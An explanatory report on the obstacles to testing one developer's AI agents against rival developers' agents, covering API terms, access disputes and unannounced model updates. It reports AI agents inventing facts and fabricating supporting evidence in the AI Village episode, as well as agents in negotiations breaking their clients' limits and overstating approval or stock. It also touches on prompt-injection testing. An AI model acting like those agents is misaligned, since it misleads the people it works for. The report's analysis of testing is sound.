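# Practical obstacles to testing one developer's AI agents against rival developers' agents

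## What a test between rival developers' agents involves

Cross-developer agent testing means running AI agents from different companies together and recording how they interact. An AI agent is software that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to carry out a task over many steps with little human help. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test their own agents before release. Those tests don't show what happens when a customer's agent running on one company's model deals with a shop's agent running on another's.

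*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for Australia's industry department by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), reports that Walmart uses agents from the firm Pactum to negotiate with its suppliers, but that the suppliers still respond through human staff. It also reports that consumers' agents have begun to appear as "users" of companies' customer services. Bargaining with an agent on each side is therefore close but not yet established, which leaves some time to test it first.

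### The parts of an agent

A model is the trained system that produces text or actions, such as one version of Claude or GPT. Most outsiders reach it through an API, a paid interface that sends requests from their software to the developer's servers, where the model runs, and returns the answers. Open-weight models are the exception because anyone can download their parameters, the numbers set by training, and run a copy on their own machines. A tester who does so avoids several of the usual obstacles, since nobody else can alter that copy.

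The product that the public uses contains more than a model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term "AI system" for one or more models combined with other parts, such as a user interface or content filters. A test through the API may bypass some of those parts, so the system tested may differ slightly from the one customers use.

Before a conversation starts, whoever deploys the model usually gives it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the other party does not normally see. In a negotiation, the system prompt would include the client's budget.

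The harness is the software around the model. In the loop Reid and colleagues describe, the model plans a step, the harness carries it out (by sending a message or looking up a price, for example), the result goes back to the model, and the cycle repeats. The harness may also manage memory and pause for human approval. Reid and colleagues reserve "scaffold" for the added tools and memory, whereas Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the company's engineers, uses "harness" and "scaffold" interchangeably. This report uses "harness" for both. An agent is a model together with its instructions, tools and harness, so any test of an agent tests all of them at once.

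A configuration is one exact combination of these parts and their settings. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, defines an agent's configuration at time t as the pair (θₜ, Σₜ), where θₜ is the model's parameters and Σₜ is everything around them. Σₜ consists of the prompts pₜ, the memory mₜ, the tools Tₜ and the control logic gₜ, which includes scheduling and safety limits.

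An agent that remembers yesterday's negotiation enters today's with a different memory m, so it is strictly no longer the same configuration. A tester therefore has to clear the memory between negotiations or keep a record of it. A customer who works through an API never sees the parameters θ and can identify them only by a version name.

A run is one complete interaction. Anthropic calls it a trial and distinguishes its transcript, the full record of messages and tool use, from its outcome, the state of the world at the end. A travel agent's transcript may end with "your flight has been booked" when the airline's database holds no reservation, and a sales agent can similarly announce a deal that was never made.

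Runs also differ with the same configuration because a model's output varies, so one good run is weak evidence that a pair of agents is reliable. If a pair respects both clients' limits in 75% of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that three in a row all go well is 0.75³, or about 42%.

### Three kinds of test

In a solo test, the tester examines a single developer's model or agent. The simplest version puts questions to the bare model and grades the replies. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) questions whether those replies show how an agent built on the same model will behave, because an agent has different inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing. The paper describes its evidence as preliminary, but the objection is a good reason to test the whole agent.

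A test of a single agent can include a second model. Anthropic notes that tests of customer-service agents often use one to play the customer. The tester still scores only the customer-service agent.

A developer can also run its own tests on a rival's model, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with each other's models in 2025. This lets people who didn't build the model examine it with a different set of questions. But the two companies' models don't interact in these tests, so each result describes only one model by itself.

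In a cross-developer pairing, the tester places configurations from two developers in the same interaction and observes what they do to each other. This is a type of multi-agent evaluation, which can be defined as an evaluation where two or more distinguishable agents built on language models interact with each other or with a shared environment through a structure fixed in advance. Names, roles or separate message histories are enough to make agents distinguishable, so two copies of one model labelled "buyer" and "seller" would qualify. A developer can run this same-model pairing without asking anyone, but practical difficulties start when the second agent belongs to someone else.

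### Who might run it

Four sorts of organisation have a reason to run such a test, and they start from very different positions.

| Tester | What it can see | What it can control | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer | Its own agent down to the parameters; the rival's replies | Its own agent; the instructions and harness that it puts around the rival's model | The rival's parameters, and possibly the rival's consent |
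| An academic group | Every message in the run | The instructions, the harness and the rules of the negotiation on both sides | The prompts and software of the real products |
| A company deploying agents | Its own instructions and logs; its real transactions | Its own agent, apart from the underlying model | Nearly everything about the other side's agent |
| A state institute | Whatever developers agree, or the law obliges them, to show | Its own test environment | Access beyond that agreement or law |

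The deploying company has the most realistic setting for a test but the least information about what happens in it. It cannot inspect the design, settings or internal state of its counterparty's agent, and each organisation's logs stay within that organisation. Reid and colleagues call this problem cross-organisational opacity. If a deal goes wrong, the company has all the messages but only its own half of the records that might explain them.

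Academic groups have roughly the reverse problem. They write both sets of instructions and can repeat a negotiation thousands of times, so they can change one thing and measure the effect. But a university's agent with a page of instructions is a stand-in for a retailer's agent, which has a customer database and approval rules, so even a clear result may not apply to the retailer's agent.

A developer that runs such a test knows far more about its own agent than about its rival's. It also has a commercial interest in the result, so readers may reasonably doubt a finding that the rival's agent is the careless one. Selling none of the agents helps state institutes' credibility, and they can negotiate for access that ordinary customers do not get. How much access they obtain varies by country and developer.

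### An example: a negotiation in 40 messages

For example, a small company might want to buy 200 laptops. Its agent has a spending limit, the seller's agent has a lowest acceptable price, and each should keep its figure secret from the other side. The agents exchange up to 40 messages, 20 from each side, about price, delivery and warranty. If they have not agreed by the fortieth message, there is no deal. Some talks would end sooner, but to keep the counting simple, this example assumes that each run uses all 40.

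Eight developers supply the agents. Each developer has three models, and each model has two settings for how much reasoning it produces before it answers. The tester runs each model and setting with three system prompts, which tell the agent to be cautious, to be neutral or to bargain hard. Each developer therefore has 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 configurations, for a total of 144, any of which could buy or sell. These figures are illustrative, but they are large enough to show where the work accumulates, and a real tester might well have more.

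*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is a close precedent for the basic design. In it, buyer and seller agents negotiated over real products, including cars, electronics and homes. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost (estimated by OpenAI's GPT-4o), and only the buyer's agent knew the budget at the start. Each agent's system prompt included an instruction to refuse any deal that broke its client's limit, and negotiations lasted at most 30 rounds.

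Nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family took part, and each one bought from and sold to every model, including itself. That gives 81 buyer-seller pairings, 48 of which were between models from different companies. GPT-4o also read each round to extract the latest price and decide whether the buyer had accepted. A rival might contest the use of an OpenAI model to assess other developers' agents.

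The agents did not always follow their instructions. Some buyers' agents spent more than their budget, and some sellers' agents sold below cost. Others paid above the retail price or kept negotiating without reaching agreement. The models date from 2025 and earlier, so the kinds of failure are a better guide to current models than how often they occurred. Stronger models seem to make fewer crude mistakes. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) found that its weakest tier of models accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2% of negotiations and its strongest tier in none, though who gained still depended on which developer's model was on which side.

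### What a solo test can miss

A test of one agent alone could catch some of these failures, but others require two agents. To check whether a buyer's agent stays within its budget, for example, a tester needs only a scripted seller whose price is above that budget.

Suppose the seller's agent writes that all 200 laptops are in the warehouse. It has no access to stock records and has inferred this from a catalogue page. The buyer's agent reports the claim to its client as fact. It then tells the seller's agent that the client has approved a non-refundable deposit, which the client had only mentioned as a possibility. The seller's agent treats this as authorization and issues the invoice. The price is within the buyer's budget and above the seller's minimum, but the client has paid a deposit on laptops that may not be in stock. Each agent trusted the other, meaning that it acted on the other's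 claim without checking it.

Both agents would have passed a test against a scripted partner that makes only true statements. A good solo test would include some false statements in the script, but the tester has to think of each one beforehand. In a live pairing, the other agent makes errors that nobody planned.

Reid and colleagues recount a similar, real case from the AI Village, a public project in which agents from several companies share a group chat and files. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a fitting name. Agents that found the file treated it as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days looking for the list while humans repeatedly told them that it did not exist.

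This is one episode with no comparison group, and four copies of a single model might have done the same. It does show that an error can pass from one developer's agent to another's and be stated more firmly along the way. It is also evidence against the hope that a group of agents from different developers will correct its own errors, since this group was already mixed.

Agents can misunderstand each other even when neither makes a false statement. Reid and colleagues point out that two organisations may mean different things by the same form field, such as "deadline". In the laptop negotiation, the seller's agent might mean the day the goods leave the warehouse, and the buyer's agent the day they arrive. Each agent uses the term consistently, so the mismatch shows up only when the two interact. Such failures often take several rounds to develop, so Reid and colleagues recommend assembling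 the agents as they will run in practice and letting them interact at length in a controlled environment.

### The work in order

For the laptop negotiation, a tester would have to take five steps, each with its own obstacle.

1. Get permission. The tester needs access to models from eight developers and must accept each one's terms. Some terms include a competitive-use clause, which forbids using a service or its output to build a rival product or model. A tester that is itself a developer has the most reason to worry about it.

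2. Fix the model version. A developer may change what it serves under a familiar name without telling users. Runs from March and runs from May could then involve different agents, with nothing in the tester's records to show it.

3. Fix the instructions. The tester can write the three system prompts in the example. Companies that deploy agents generally keep theirs private, and their products contain further software that an outsider cannot inspect.

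4. Choose the pairings. The 144 configurations form thousands of cross-developer pairings before the tester repeats a single run. Most will have to go untested, and the tester needs a defensible reason for the ones it keeps.

5. Run the negotiations. Every run sends at least 20 requests to each of two developers. Rate limits, which cap how much a customer may use in a given time, slow the work down while the bills mount. Either developer's safety controls may also cut off a negotiation halfway, leaving the tester to decide whether that counts as a result.

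## Getting permission: what API terms allow a competitor or researcher to do

To run the laptop negotiation, a tester has to accept the contract of every developer whose model takes part. When an agent built on Claude sells a laptop to one built on GPT, each message is output under one contract and input under the other. Both contracts apply to the same transcript, so where they differ, the tester has to follow the stricter one.

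Competitive-use clauses cause most of the permission problems, although they do not mention conversations between rival models. Whether a test violates them depends on who runs it and what happens to the transcripts.

### What the competitive-use clauses forbid

Clause D.4 of Anthropic's Commercial Terms forbids customers to access the services "to build a competing product or service", which includes training a competing model, without Anthropic's express approval. It also forbids them to reverse engineer the services or to support anyone else who attempts any of these things. The wording is reproduced in *Use Restrictions and Competing Products*, a record from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. The Commercial Terms were still dated 17 June 2025 when ConductAtlas checked them on 21 October 2026. The same wording appears in Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service*, which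 are for schools and teachers, so it seems to be standard text that was not written especially for rival laboratories.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which applies in addition to the contract, forbids training an AI model on Claude's outputs without prior authorization, whether or not the new model competes with Claude. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas.

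OpenAI's ban is narrower, since clause 3.3 of its May 2025 Services Agreement prohibits customers only from using output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products and services. OpenAI has since replaced that version with one that ConductAtlas (2026) lists as effective from 1 January 2026, so a new customer should check whether the clause has changed.

Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) forbid customers from using the service "to develop models that compete with the Services". Another version of the terms includes the same sentence and adds that the API is for developers with professional or business purposes.

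xAI, the developer of Grok, casts its net wider. ConductAtlas' *Prohibition On Competing Model Development* (2026) quotes its general terms, which cover competing "models or services" and also forbid distilling model data. xAI's enterprise terms go further still and bar customers from using a service to help develop any product that is similar to it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek took the opposite position in January 2025, when it announced with its R1 model that customers could use API output to fine-tune and distill other models.

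| Terms | Date of the text | What the customer may not do | Could it catch an agent built without training a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Commercial Terms | June 2025 | Access the service to build a competing product or service | Yes |
| Anthropic, Usage Policy | November 2026 | Train any AI model on outputs without authorization | No |
| OpenAI, Services Agreement | May 2025 | Use output to develop competing AI models | No |
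| Google, Gemini API terms | December 2024 | Use the service to develop competing models | No |
| xAI, general terms | May 2026 | Use the service or output to develop competing models or services | Yes |

The last column matters most to companies that don't train models. Suppose a start-up sells a purchasing agent that runs on other companies' models. It writes the prompts and the harness, and tests several models against each other to see which bargains best. OpenAI's and Google's clauses don't apply to the start-up because it develops no model. Anthropic's clause might apply, since Anthropic sells its own agents and a purchasing agent could be a "competing product or service". ConductAtlas points out that the agreement does not define the phrase.

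OpenAI's agreement has a "Permitted Exception" that lets customers use output to develop models that mainly classify or organize data, provided that they don't distribute or sell them. (Customers may also fine-tune OpenAI's own models through its fine-tuning service.) A tester with 10,000 transcripts could therefore train a small classifier on GPT's messages to flag negotiations in which an agent lied about laptop stock. If the tester released the classifier alongside a paper, the exception would no longer cover it, though OpenAI would still have to show that such a narrow classifier competes with its products.

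But the other half of each transcript may come from Claude, and Anthropic's Usage Policy has no such exception. Training a classifier on both halves requires Anthropic's authorization even if OpenAI's terms permit it. The tester could avoid the problem by having people or an existing model label the transcripts, which involves no training.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also each ban reverse engineering. OpenAI's definition includes decompiling, "model extraction or stealing attacks" and any other attempt to discover the source code or underlying components of its services. An ordinary negotiation between agents involves none of this, but a test in which one agent tries to extract the other's hidden instructions comes much closer, because those instructions could count as an underlying component if OpenAI wrote them.

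### Measuring a rival and learning from it

A developer that tests its agent against a rival's can use the results in ways that range from harmless to clearly forbidden, and contracts differ on which uses they allow.

Counting how often each agent broke its client's limit is harmless. A less clear case is when the developer's engineers read the transcripts, see that their agent concedes too early, and rewrite its system prompt. This uses the rival's output to improve a product without developing a model. OpenAI's and Google's terms probably allow it, but Anthropic's could forbid it. All three forbid the developer from training its next model on the rival's messages.

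While a model is in training, its developer saves several versions and has to choose one. If it picks the version that bargains best against GPT, it has used GPT's output to develop a competing model, even without training on that output. The verb "develop" is broad enough to cover this, as well as almost any evaluation that a developer takes seriously, since developers usually look for faults in order to fix them.

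Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed over roughly this distinction in the summer of 2025. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic announced on 1 August that it had revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API. Anthropic's spokesperson, Christopher Nulty, said that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, ahead of the launch of GPT-5. He called this "a direct violation of our terms of service".

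The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* summarizes WIRED's reporting on how OpenAI used Claude. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools through the API and systematically compared it with its own models on coding, creative writing, and responses to prompts about child sexual abuse material, self-harm and defamation. Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation* reproduces WIRED's report that the results helped OpenAI compare its models' behavior and "make adjustments as needed".

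OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems to benchmark progress and improve safety was standard in the industry. Its chief communications officer, Hannah Wong, called the decision disappointing and noted that Anthropic still had access to OpenAI's API. Nulty said Anthropic would continue to give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, which he also called standard practice, but The Decoder reported that Anthropic had not clarified whether OpenAI would still qualify.

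Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in public that competitors may evaluate each other's models. They disagreed about whether OpenAI had stayed within that limit, and the published accounts don't settle it. Engineers who use Claude Code to write software for GPT-5 are using it to build a competing product, which section D.4 of Anthropic's terms clearly forbids. Comparing two models' answers about self-harm looks like a safety evaluation, at least until someone uses the results to adjust their own model. Neither company published logs showing how much of each took place.

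D.4 contains no exception for benchmarking or safety evaluation, so competitors were relying for permission on industry custom and, after the dispute, on a spokesperson's statement to a magazine. A developer that wants to run thousands of negotiations against Claude would be wise to get written permission first, and that permission should cover whether its engineers may act on what they find.

### Access that depends on who owns the customer

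Two months earlier, in June 2025, Anthropic had withdrawn most access to Claude from Windsurf, a coding tool, for a related reason. It did so after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the company. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd "to be selling Claude to OpenAI", according to The Decoder, and also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity. The purchase fell through, and Windsurf's executives went to Google instead.

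OpenAI made a similar decision in 2026. On 14 August, SpaceX, which already owned xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of the parent company of Cursor, another coding tool. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end the contract under which Cursor offered OpenAI's models. It proposed a shutoff date of 12 November, 76 days away, which it described as the maximum notice under the contract. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms, given its experience with Elon Musk's other companies, and cited a contract that it said Twitter had broken after Musk bought it. It did not accuse Cursor of a breach.

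Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, answered that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure". He put OpenAI's share of Cursor's user traffic at about 5%. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports that users could still have reached the models through Cursor with their own OpenAI key, or through cloud services such as Microsoft Azure.

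OpenAI has since reversed the cutoff. On 3 December, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* that OpenAI's models will stay in the product under a new deal with SpaceX, which has renamed it Grok Build.

A commercial negotiation reversed the decision, and a tester who spends a few thousand dollars on usage has no comparable leverage. Someone who planned a year of cross-developer runs on such an arrangement in August would have had to plan for 76 days instead, then replan in December. Unlike in the dispute over Claude Code, a change of owner, or the prospect of one, was enough in the Cursor and Windsurf cases, and nobody had to show that the customer itself had misused a model.

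### Why a large test can look like copying

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs to give it some of the other's abilities at a fraction of the cost. Competitive-use clauses exist mainly to prevent this, and it became an open grievance in 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* covers both Musk's admission that xAI had distilled OpenAI's output and OpenAI's accusation against DeepSeek. In its statement on Cursor, OpenAI cited Musk's sworn testimony as a reason for distrust.

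A cross-developer test outwardly resembles distillation in several ways. One account sends thousands of similar automated requests and stores all the answers, and the customer may be an AI company or a university that the developer has never heard of. However, a copier wants answers to a wide range of problems, while the laptop test repeats one scenario with small changes. Staff who read the traffic would probably notice this difference, but automated monitoring may act before anyone reads it.

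Splitting the runs among many accounts to attract less attention could itself breach the contracts, since OpenAI's contract bans any configuration meant to avoid usage limits. Anthropic's policy also forbids customers from opening a new account to get around a ban. A tester does better to use one account in its own name and to write to each developer first, describing the experiment and estimating its volume.

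### Limits on region, preview models and publication

Some terms unrelated to competition can still stop a test or keep its results private. OpenAI forbids customers to use its services, or offer access to them, outside the countries on its list, and Anthropic and Google have their own lists. A researcher working alone has only one location to check, but a consortium has to check every member's country against every developer's list. Letting a partner log in to the test environment from another country may also count as offering access there.

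Developers often release the new models that testers most want to examine as previews. Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* allow customers to use such products only for evaluation and testing, which suits a tester, but forbid them to disclose the output to a third party without Google's written permission.

This rule would restrict only what the tester publishes in a solo test, but in a cross-developer pairing the preview model's messages go straight to another company's servers. Read literally, the rule forbids even the first message of the negotiation. Google lifts both restrictions for a list of products when customers use them through its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. The list includes Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and paid preview products in general, so the problem is mostly limited to Google's free previews. A tester would still need to check the list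 for each model.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated 13 November, offer beta services for testing and evaluation, and the beta clause does not ban publishing output. The May 2025 Services Agreement has a broader publicity clause, which bars customers from using OpenAI's name or logo on their websites or in their media and marketing materials without written permission. The clause is evidently about advertising, and it would be strange to apply it to a research paper that names GPT as one of the models tested. A company that publishes a flattering comparison on its own site would have a weaker argument that the clause doesn't apply. The agreement also incorporates a Sharing and Publication Policy, which testers also need to read.

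Free access creates another problem, specific to tests involving two developers. Under its December 2024 terms, Google uses what customers submit to its unpaid services to improve its products and machine-learning technology. If a tester runs Claude against Gemini on Gemini's free quota, Google may therefore learn from Claude's messages. Anthropic forbids customers to support a third party's attempt to train a competing model. It might be hard to show that a tester who only wanted to save money had broken this rule, but a paid Gemini account avoids the question, because Google does not use paid customers' prompts and responses to improve its products. Google also applies the paid rules to free use in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

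Letting an agent look things up can add restrictions. Google offers a feature that bases Gemini's answers on Google Search, which a seller's agent might use to check the market price of a laptop. Under the same terms, customers may not analyze or learn from those answers, and they may store the text only for narrow purposes. A study that keeps every message and examines it afterwards would break both rules. The tester can avoid this by turning the feature off and giving the agent a fixed price list, which also makes the runs easier to compare.

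### Whether a court would enforce the terms

Peter Henderson, a computer scientist and lawyer at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, doubt that many of these restrictions would survive a lawsuit. Their article *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) starts from the premise that a license normally depends on a property right. For example, a film studio can impose conditions on people who copy its film because copying it without permission is illegal.

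In the United States, AI developers mostly have no copyright in the text their models generate, because copyright law protects works by human authors. Henderson and Lemley argue that a model's parameters probably aren't protected either. OpenAI's agreement is consistent with this, since it assigns the customer all of OpenAI's rights in the output, "if any".

A developer could still argue that the customer breached the contract, whatever copyright law provides. Henderson and Lemley reply that federal copyright law can override state contract claims that would recreate control over copying that federal law withholds, and they note that recent court decisions have moved in this direction. They expect courts to be less willing to enforce bans on competition than bans on harmful use, because courts have additional reasons to distrust a contract that suppresses competitors. When they wrote, no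 developer had sued for damages or an injunction over such terms, although several had suspended accounts.

If the terms are unenforceable, developers lose a tool against people who use models to do harm. Henderson and Lemley accept this drawback of their argument and would prefer legislatures to decide which uses are unlawful.

The argument is encouraging for testers but hard to rely on. It is a scholarly prediction about American law, and OpenAI's May 2025 agreement places customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom under Irish law, which has no direct equivalent to a rule about federal and state claims. The agreement also sends most disputes to private arbitration, so a public ruling is less likely to settle the matter.

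The same agreement caps each side's total liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, with exceptions that include gross negligence and willful misconduct. A university group that spent $6,000 on GPT in that period would ordinarily owe OpenAI at most $6,000 for a careless breach, but the cap might not protect a developer that knowingly trained on the transcripts.

In any case, a developer doesn't need a court to end a test. OpenAI may suspend a customer that violates its agreement or policies. Anthropic's Usage Policy sets a lower threshold, allowing it to throttle, suspend or terminate access if it suspects that a customer may have violated the policy. The eight developers in the laptop test form 28 pairs. If one developer closes the tester's account, seven of those pairs are lost, and the tester may have no result to publish about that developer. By the time a lawyer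 has shown that the clause was void, the models will probably be out of date.

### Safe harbors for researchers

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, proposes a safe harbor as a remedy. Under a safe harbor, a developer promises not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith under stated rules. Such testing includes red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave. Several hundred researchers and others signed an open letter supporting the idea.

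In the legal part of the proposal, developers promise not to sue researchers who follow rules for responsible disclosure, such as reporting a flaw to the developer before publishing it. The technical part protects researchers' accounts from suspension. Automated filters cannot reliably distinguish a researcher from an attacker, so the paper suggests that developers let universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers in advance, or at least give suspended researchers a fair appeal.

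OpenAI responded to an early draft of the paper by extending its existing legal protection to academic research on model safety, though the paper still found the scope unclear. Anthropic grants permission case by case. Its Usage Policy requires prior authorization for jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and prompt injection (hiding instructions in material the model reads). Anthropic also runs verification programs that adjust the safeguards for approved users, but these cover cybersecurity and the life sciences, which have little to do with tasks such as buying laptops.

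The technical part of the proposal matters more for cross-developer testing, because researchers are much more likely to have an account suspended than to be sued. Even a generous version would need changes. If seven of eight developers protect a researcher's account, the eighth can still suspend the researcher and remove a quarter of the developer pairs from the study. A safe harbor for academic or public-interest work also leaves out rival developers, who are most at risk from the competitive-use clauses and often have the best engineers for the job.

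One fair objection to protecting rivals is that a developer could label any attempt to copy a competitor as a safety test, and the competitor would see only the requests, not their purpose. One possible compromise is to protect rivals only if they let an outside body hold the transcripts and release just the agreed measurements. That would preserve most of the test's safety value while withholding the material that a copier wants.

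### Four testers and the laptop negotiation

A rival developer has the least secure position. If Google wants its agent to buy laptops from agents built by the other seven companies, OpenAI's clause allows Google to run the negotiations and count broken spending limits. But Google should have written consent from each of the seven before its engineers change anything in response, because under the broadest wording even a list of its own agent's mistakes might "help develop" a competing product. It can lower the risk by giving the transcripts to a separate evaluation team that passes only totals to the people who train models. Google also risks losing access for work unrelated to the test. When Anthropic acted against OpenAI, it withdrew API access in general, including for any legitimate work that depended on it.

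An academic group does not compete with the developers, so the main clauses hardly restrict its runs, but sharing the data is riskier. Good scientific practice is to publish the transcripts, but anyone who downloads 10,000 negotiations by Claude and GPT can use them to train a model. Anthropic could argue that the group, by posting them openly, had supported third parties in training competing models. The group can reduce this risk by releasing the transcripts on request to named researchers who agree not to train on them. If one of the eight developers pays for the study and receives the raw transcripts, that developer may appear to be using the group to get around its own contracts.

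The group also needs Anthropic's authorization to instruct the seller's agent to plant hidden commands in a price list that Claude will read, because this is a deliberate attempt at prompt injection. Telling the agent to bargain hard requires no special approval. If an agent plants hidden commands unprompted, the group has not intended it, but Anthropic's monitoring may react the same way.

The start-up with a purchasing agent faces less legal risk than Google but more practical risk, because it tests on the same services that run its product. A suspension would disrupt both its experiment and its service to paying customers. Before its product depends on their models, it should ask Anthropic and xAI in particular whether they regard its agent as a competitor. OpenAI's promise to defend customers against intellectual-property claims excludes claims that arise from combining its services with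 other companies' products, as a cross-developer test does. Selling the company to a developer could also end its access altogether, as nearly happened to Cursor.

A state institute sells no agents, so it has little reason to fear the ban on competing products. Anthropic's Usage Policy also allows contracts that adapt its restrictions to the public mission of certain government customers. An institute would still have to ask for permission to attack the agents, use unreleased models and publish results that name the developers. It runs a particular risk when it shares results. If it shows OpenAI the full transcripts of Claude's negotiations so that OpenAI can correct a fault in GPT, it may be supporting a competitor under D.4. It also can't lend its access to a university that does the work on its behalf, because OpenAI's agreement forbids customers from transferring API keys to third parties.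 The institute would have to run the tests itself or have the university written into its agreement with each developer.

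## Fixing the model version when developers update without notice

A tester with permission from all eight developers still has to know which models took part in the laptop negotiation. The tester's software sends each request to an endpoint, an address where an API offers one model under one name. Eight developers with three models each have 24 endpoints in total. The tester selects a model by name, but the developer decides which model that name refers to and can change it during the test.

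### How a model can change behind its name

Many model names are aliases, which point to whichever version the developer currently recommends. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) compared the public documentation and APIs of nine developers. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases over nineteen months. Anthropic and Google also state that their aliases move to newer versions. Only two of the nine publish a central list of the version each alias currently points to.

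A model can also behave differently when its parameters stay the same. The hardware and software that run the model, called the serving stack, affect the text it produces, and developers often change them to save time and money. Quantization compresses a model by storing its parameters as less precise numbers, so that it needs less memory. Abraham and Bucknall also looked at seven companies that host models built by others and found that only Together AI states the precision of each model. Together serves OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b in a compressed format called MXFP4, but Groq serves the same model without stating its precision.

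Some services route requests, meaning software chooses a model or group of servers for each one. For example, a developer might send easy questions to a cheaper model. None of the nine developers discloses to customers through its API which route a request took.

A developer can also have a fallback model answer when a safety filter is triggered. This complicates tests between rival developers' agents because one agent's message may trigger the other's filter. If the seller's agent sends a message that looks like a scam, a more cautious model might write the buyer's next reply before the original model resumes the negotiation. Two different models would then have acted as the buyer in one run, and which models those were would depend on what the seller wrote.

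Developers also retire models. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September. A tester may therefore still find a retired model on another company's service, though possibly with a different serving stack or filters. Groq automatically redirects requests for some old Llama models to newer ones, so a script written for an old model keeps running but returns answers from its replacement.

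### What a snapshot promises

A snapshot is a dated model version that the developer says it will keep unchanged until retirement. Testers can prevent the most obvious kind of change by "pinning" a snapshot, which means using its exact name instead of an alias. All nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample offer dated or otherwise versioned names, but only five document how to pin a snapshot. From the Claude 4.6 generation onward, Anthropic's fixed names carry no date, so they can be mistaken for aliases.

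A developer's promise to keep a model snapshot unchanged mainly concerns the model and may not cover the serving stack, safety filters or routing. Settings that reduce randomness, such as a temperature of zero or a fixed seed, cannot keep the same snapshot in service.

Outsiders also cannot check the promise directly. An API response usually includes a model name, but that name is only the developer's claim. Abraham and Bucknall found no developer that lets an outsider confirm that the model answering a request is the one in its published safety evaluation. One author scored the developers and the other audited the evidence, so individual scores are debatable, but they searched specifically for counterexamples to each score of zero.

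Replicate, a company that hosts models, already has a better system. It identifies each deployment by a hash, a code computed from the deployment's contents. A tester who records the hash can check months later whether the deployment is identical. Developers of closed models could offer something similar, although a hash of the parameters alone would not cover filters or routing.

Contracts add little protection against unannounced updates. Clause 2.3 of OpenAI's May 2025 Services Agreement allows periodic updates and requires OpenAI to notify the customer only if an update "materially reduces the Services functionality". The customer then has five business days to decide whether to leave, with 30 days' notice. OpenAI may change beta services at any time without notice. The wording may differ in the version in force since January 2026.

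An update that makes GPT a tougher negotiator does not reduce functionality, so OpenAI would not have to mention it under this clause, even though it could overturn the result of the laptop test. The tester has a somewhat better argument under clause 12.1, in which OpenAI warrants that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. If the documentation describes a snapshot as fixed, changing it might breach the warranty, but the tester would first have to show that the snapshot had changed.

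### How to detect a change from the text alone

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on seven kinds of task. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, partly because it had become less responsive to requests to reason step by step. GPT-3.5 got much better at the same task. But OpenAI had openly labelled these as different versions, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. So the study shows how much two versions can differ, which is a good reason to avoid aliases, but not that a snapshot changed.

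*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test that can provide evidence that the model behind an API has changed. The test needs only the text that the API returns, so it works with any developer's model. A tester could use it to check whether a GPT endpoint changed between day 1 and day 30.

1. Choose 25 fixed prompts and limit the length of the answers. Gao and colleagues took fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages and asked the model to continue each one for up to 50 tokens.

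2. On day 1, send each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's normal randomness in place, and store the 250 answers. Repeat this on day 30.

3. Line up two answers to the same prompt and count the share of positions where both have the same character. Do this for every pair of answers to that prompt, then average the results over all prompts. This gives three numbers: *a* for pairs within day 1, *b* for pairs within day 30, and *c* for pairs with one answer from each day.

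4. Calculate *d* = *a* + *b* − 2*c*. If nothing has changed, answers from different days match about as well as answers from the same day, and *d* is close to zero. If *a* and *b* are both 0.30 and *c* is 0.26, *d* is 0.08.

5. Find out how large *d* can get by chance. For each prompt, shuffle the 20 answers, deal them into two groups of ten, and recalculate *d*. Repeat the shuffle 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled values are as large as the real one, conclude that the endpoint has changed.

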